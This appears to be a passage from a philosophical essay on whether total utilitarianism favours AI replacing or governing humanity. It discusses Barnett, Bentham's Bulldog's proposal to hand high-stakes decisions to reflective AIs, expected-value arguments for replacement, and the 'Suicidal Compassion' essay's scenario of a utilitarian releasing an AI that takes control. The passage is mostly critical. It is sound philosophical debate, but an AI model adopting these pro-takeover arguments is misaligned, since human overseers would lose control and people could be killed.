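So Barnett is right that the comparison with an asteroid needs an extra premise, but the premise can be quite weak. A total utilitarian who thought the machines' future would be 99% as good as ours should still accept a very long delay. But if she expected it to be better than ours, she would have just as strong a reason to welcome the takeover.

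*r* may well be small, because a machine can have feelings that matter without wanting anything good. It might fill the galaxy with factories or copies of some pointless pattern because its training happened to give it that goal, and any happiness in its civilisation would be a by-product. If humans would devote a hundredth of their resources to happy lives and the machines only a hundred-thousandth, *r* would be 0.001.

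In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter argues against successionism that an AI whose goals have gone wrong will not try to promote anybody's well-being, including that of other machines. Even people who hope for a flourishing machine civilisation therefore need to know how to give machines the right goals. Another commenter replies that a machine could go wrong in many ways and still be very good at making itself happy. That is possible, but it would take some luck, and a single happy machine would not amount to a flourishing civilisation.

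Barnett answers that future AI systems won't have arbitrary goals, because people will train them on human writing and they will probably share many of our concepts. He also thinks humans have set a low standard, citing factory farming. Bentham's Bulldog, a utilitarian blogger, is even more pessimistic about humans in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest post for the research group Forethought. He guesses that a future nobody steers by moral values would have less than 1% of the value of the best possible future, and he expects such a future if humans keep control. If he is right, a future under machines could be nearly worthless and still be no worse than one under humans.

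A reply to Barnett therefore has to compare the two futures, not just give a low estimate for the machines. Humans have some advantages in that comparison. We are conscious, most of us want at least our own families to be happy, and children inherit much of what their parents care about through genes and upbringing. Barnett suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" to see how parochial such arguments sound. This fairly challenges anyone who prefers human values only because they are her own. But a total utilitarian compares how much welfare each civilisation would produce, and she can expect more from humans without being partial to them.

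### Keeping the choice open

Barnett thinks that we know too little to say which future would be better, and that we should suspend judgement. But equal uncertainty about the two futures doesn't make them equally attractive, because surviving humans can still let machines replace them later. The earlier calculation about waiting showed how valuable this option could be, and the delay is short compared with a billion years. One of Barnett's critics argues that a two-percentage-point increase in the chance of an excellent future, rather than a mediocre one, matters far more than getting there ten years sooner. If the mediocre future is worth very little, that increase is worth nearly 20 million years of the excellent one.

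Barnett objects that such caution would also have delayed the Industrial Revolution. Perhaps a delay would have been right, given how little people then knew about where it would lead. In any case, people were still around after the Industrial Revolution to correct its mistakes, which would not be true if machines replaced humanity.

Bentham's Bulldog doubts that leaving power with humans is the safer default, since humans have also kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. He may be right about power, because either humans or machines could refuse to give it up. But extinction is different, because the legal process he suggests for letting humans take back control after an early handover would be useless if no humans were left.

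The calculation about waiting also assumed that people would act on what they learned. But Bentham's Bulldog points out that people who conclude that eating meat is wrong rarely stop eating it, and he expects humanity to ignore even reliable moral advice if it sounds strange. In any case, keeping options open gives a total utilitarian a reason only to postpone replacement until she knows more.

### Uncertainty about morality itself

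A person can also be unsure whether total utilitarianism is true. Suppose she gives it a probability of 10%, and that on this theory the machines' future is worth 1,000 and humanity's is worth 1. She gives the other 90% to a theory on which losing humanity would be a loss of 100 on the same scale. If she weights the gain or loss under each theory by its probability, replacement has an expected gain of 99.9 and an expected loss of 90. She would have to favour replacement, although she thinks it is probably wrong.

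This method favours the theory with the largest numbers, and Bostrom's numbers are very large. A star that could support 10²⁵ digital minds would support only 10¹⁰ humans. If replacement multiplied welfare by the same factor of 10¹⁵, even a one-in-a-trillion chance that total utilitarianism was true would be enough to favour replacement. She could reject the calculation because there is no obvious way to compare units of value between theories, but she would then need another way to account for her uncertainty.

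One alternative is to imagine a parliament in which each theory has seats in proportion to its support. Bentham's Bulldog proposes this for the case where there are no objective moral truths. If half of humanity would accept total utilitarianism after careful thought, 30% a person-affecting view and 20% a critical-level view, the AI should act as though delegates in those proportions had to decide together. The total utilitarians could not win just by promising larger numbers, but they would need to persuade only one more delegate, so a simple majority vote would not reliably protect humanity. Making the delegates bargain would be safer, since each group would get some of what it cares about most.

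Longtermists can also allow for the possibility that utilitarianism is false by accepting a constraint against killing. Bostrom says that views which mix utilitarian and other considerations may or may not reach his conclusion about safety, depending on what they add. A constraint against killing would matter a good deal to Barnett's comparison, because the people who died of old age during a pause would die because nobody had saved them, whereas the victims of a takeover would die because somebody had built the machines. Many people think killing is worse than failing to save, which gives them a non-utilitarian reason for delay. This reason is not speciesist, since the same constraint could protect sentient aliens or machines.

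It is hard to say how the constraint applies to risks. If it forbade every risk of killing someone, nobody could drive a car. If it permits small risks, it needs a limit, although a 1% chance of killing eight billion people without their consent is surely above any reasonable one.

### The stars for machines, the solar system for us

Bentham's Bulldog combines the idea of a bargain with a proposal about who should govern. He wants humans to hand most of the highest-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on morality and change their values when they find good reasons to. He argues that such systems could be more virtuous and intelligent than people and make decisions much faster. He compares this to electing representatives. One way to do this would be to give digital minds political rights, after which they might soon outnumber human voters.

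He would not hand over control yet. The systems would first need to be free of hidden motives, better than the best humans at philosophy, stable in their aims and opposed to making their present values permanent. They would also need to have done well at smaller tasks, such as running a company.

Humans would remain under the compromise he describes, so it is not a proposal for replacement. People would control the solar system and "a big slice of resources", and would continue to govern nearby space by values like our present ones. The AI systems would decide what to do with the rest of the universe. He thinks most people care little about distant galaxies, which would take a very long time to reach anyway, so they would give up almost nothing they want.

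A total utilitarian would also give up almost nothing by leaving humans only the Sun and its planets. The Sun is one of the supercluster's 10¹³ stars, a far smaller share than Shulman and Bostrom's 0.01%, but the solar system could support everyone alive today.

It is less certain whether the AI systems would respect the bargain. They are supposed to pursue whatever is objectively best, if anything is. If total utilitarianism is true, they might conclude that it is wrong to leave ten billion humans with a star that could support 10²⁵ happy minds. Häggström's objection to Bostrom's galactic preserve also applies. The bargain would be safe only if the systems gave great weight to keeping agreements, or if humans could still enforce it, which would be hard once machines controlled everything else.

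The delegates might also object to what happened in distant space. Bentham's Bulldog notes that the best world on the total view could be bad on a critical-level view if it contained vast numbers of lives below the critical level. He concedes that a distant future like that might horrify most people. In that case, distance would not make the bargain acceptable to everyone.

It is also hard to tell whether a machine is good at ethics. Bentham's Bulldog argues that giving humans a veto would be like letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. But chess players can be judged by their results, and ethics has no comparable test. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers to judge the machines, then asking the best machines whether moral truths exist. Philosophers might be able to recognise careful reasoning, but they disagree about most of the questions at issue,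 so they could not easily confirm that the answers were right.

His best argument is that human values will change a great deal over thousands of years unless somebody fixes them in place, and we would not want the ancient Egyptians to have fixed ours. If strange values are coming anyway, he reasons, it would be better if they came from careful reflection. This is a good reason to want more reflection, but a weaker reason to leave it to machines, because people may reasonably care about taking part in decisions that change what they value.

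### "Suicidal Compassion" and its critics

In September 2026, AI Frontiers published *Suicidal Compassion*, which cites the argument for handing decisions to reflective AIs as a warning sign. The essay recommends Hendrycks's theory, Eigenism, in place of utilitarianism, and the forum post that started the discussion of the essay attributes it to him. *Suicidal Compassion* makes a philosophical claim about total utilitarianism and another claim about the people who work at AI companies.

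The philosophical claim applies the earlier argument from total welfare to sentient AI. AI Frontiers adds that even utilitarians who would like to reserve something for humans might accept a risk of human extinction. If the public voted to limit AI's power permanently, a utilitarian who thought this would prevent an immense amount of machine happiness might release an AI that can take control, without intending anyone's death.

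This is a fair worry about someone who is certain of total utilitarianism and confident that the machines would flourish. It applies less to a utilitarian who has doubts. A commenter in the forum discussion points out that she might want humans to stay in control because the AI systems might feel nothing, suffer, or build a poor future. The commenter also finds effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources, almost obsessively worried about human extinction.

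The commenter also complains that the essay rejects impartiality mainly because its conclusion is unwelcome, and notes that slave owners would have found impartiality unwelcome too. The comparison is a useful reminder that humans have a stake in the question. But freeing the slaves did not require the owners to die, and people who object to being killed are not just defending a privilege. Another commenter objects to Eigenism, the essay's alternative, because it seems to give a family dog about three quarters as much weight as all strangers from different cultures combined.

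The claim that many staff are utilitarians or lean that way needs a different kind of evidence. Much of the evidence in AI Frontiers consists of links between senior staff and effective altruism. But someone can have links to the movement without accepting total utilitarianism, and can accept the theory without wanting humans to disappear. The essay acknowledges that perhaps none of the people it describes endorse extinction.

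It also cites the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 5% of AI professionals think we should embrace human extinction because AI will be fitter to survive, and that about 10% are comfortable with it because AI will be morally superior to us. These estimates don't come from a survey, but if they are roughly right, such views are uncommon but not negligible. The 10% may include people who aren't utilitarians, since someone could think AI morally superior because it was more honest or less cruel.

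AI Frontiers calls for the US government to stop utilitarians at AI companies from guiding the technology. Its better argument is that a small group should not gamble with everyone's future. That argument doesn't depend on how many of the group are utilitarians, because a company whose staff all believed in human rights could still build a machine that killed everyone by mistake.
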